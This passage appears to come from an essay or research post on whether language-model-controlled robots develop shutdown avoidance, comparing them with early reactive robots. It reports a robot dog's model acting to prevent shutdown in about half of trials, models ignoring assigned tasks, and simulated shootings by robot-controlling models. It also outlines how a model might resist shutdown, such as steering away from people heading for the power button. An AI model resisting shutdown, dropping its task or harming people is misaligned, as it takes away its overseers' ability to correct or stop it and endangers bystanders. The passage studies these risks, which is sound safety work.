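Like Herbert, the language model that directed the robot dog had no written utility function. It still acted to prevent a shutdown in about half of the simulated trials, so leaving out a written utility function does not rule out this behavior.

The language model's instructions stated its task, so it had something closer to a central goal than Herbert did. But nothing in its construction forces it to check each action against those instructions. In the poison experiment, half of the models ignored the assigned task in four of their six runs.

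Putting a language model in control of a robot doesn't guarantee convergent behavior either. The five models that Kezin and colleagues tested controlled the same robot in the same scenes, but their results ranged from no shootings to 21 in 30 runs. Thorstad's point about bank robbery applies here too, since an agent with several goals may turn down something that would help with one of them.

A language model's ability to resist shutdown also depends on which parts of the robot it can control. A model that can only send walking speeds can't interfere with a button that cuts the power directly, though it might steer the robot away from people heading for the button. A model with access to the software that carries out a shutdown has more ways to resist.

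Early robots therefore seem to have lacked unprogrammed self-preservation mainly because they couldn't connect a future shutdown with anything they were doing. Giving a robot that ability can produce shutdown avoidance without a utility function, at least in some models and situations. Architecture still partly explains the early robots' behavior, because Brooks deliberately left out prediction. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that a designer can't keep leaving it out and still get a robot that handles many long tasks. Training a reactive controller until it succeeds at those tasks would build predictions into its policy, whether or not the designer wanted them.
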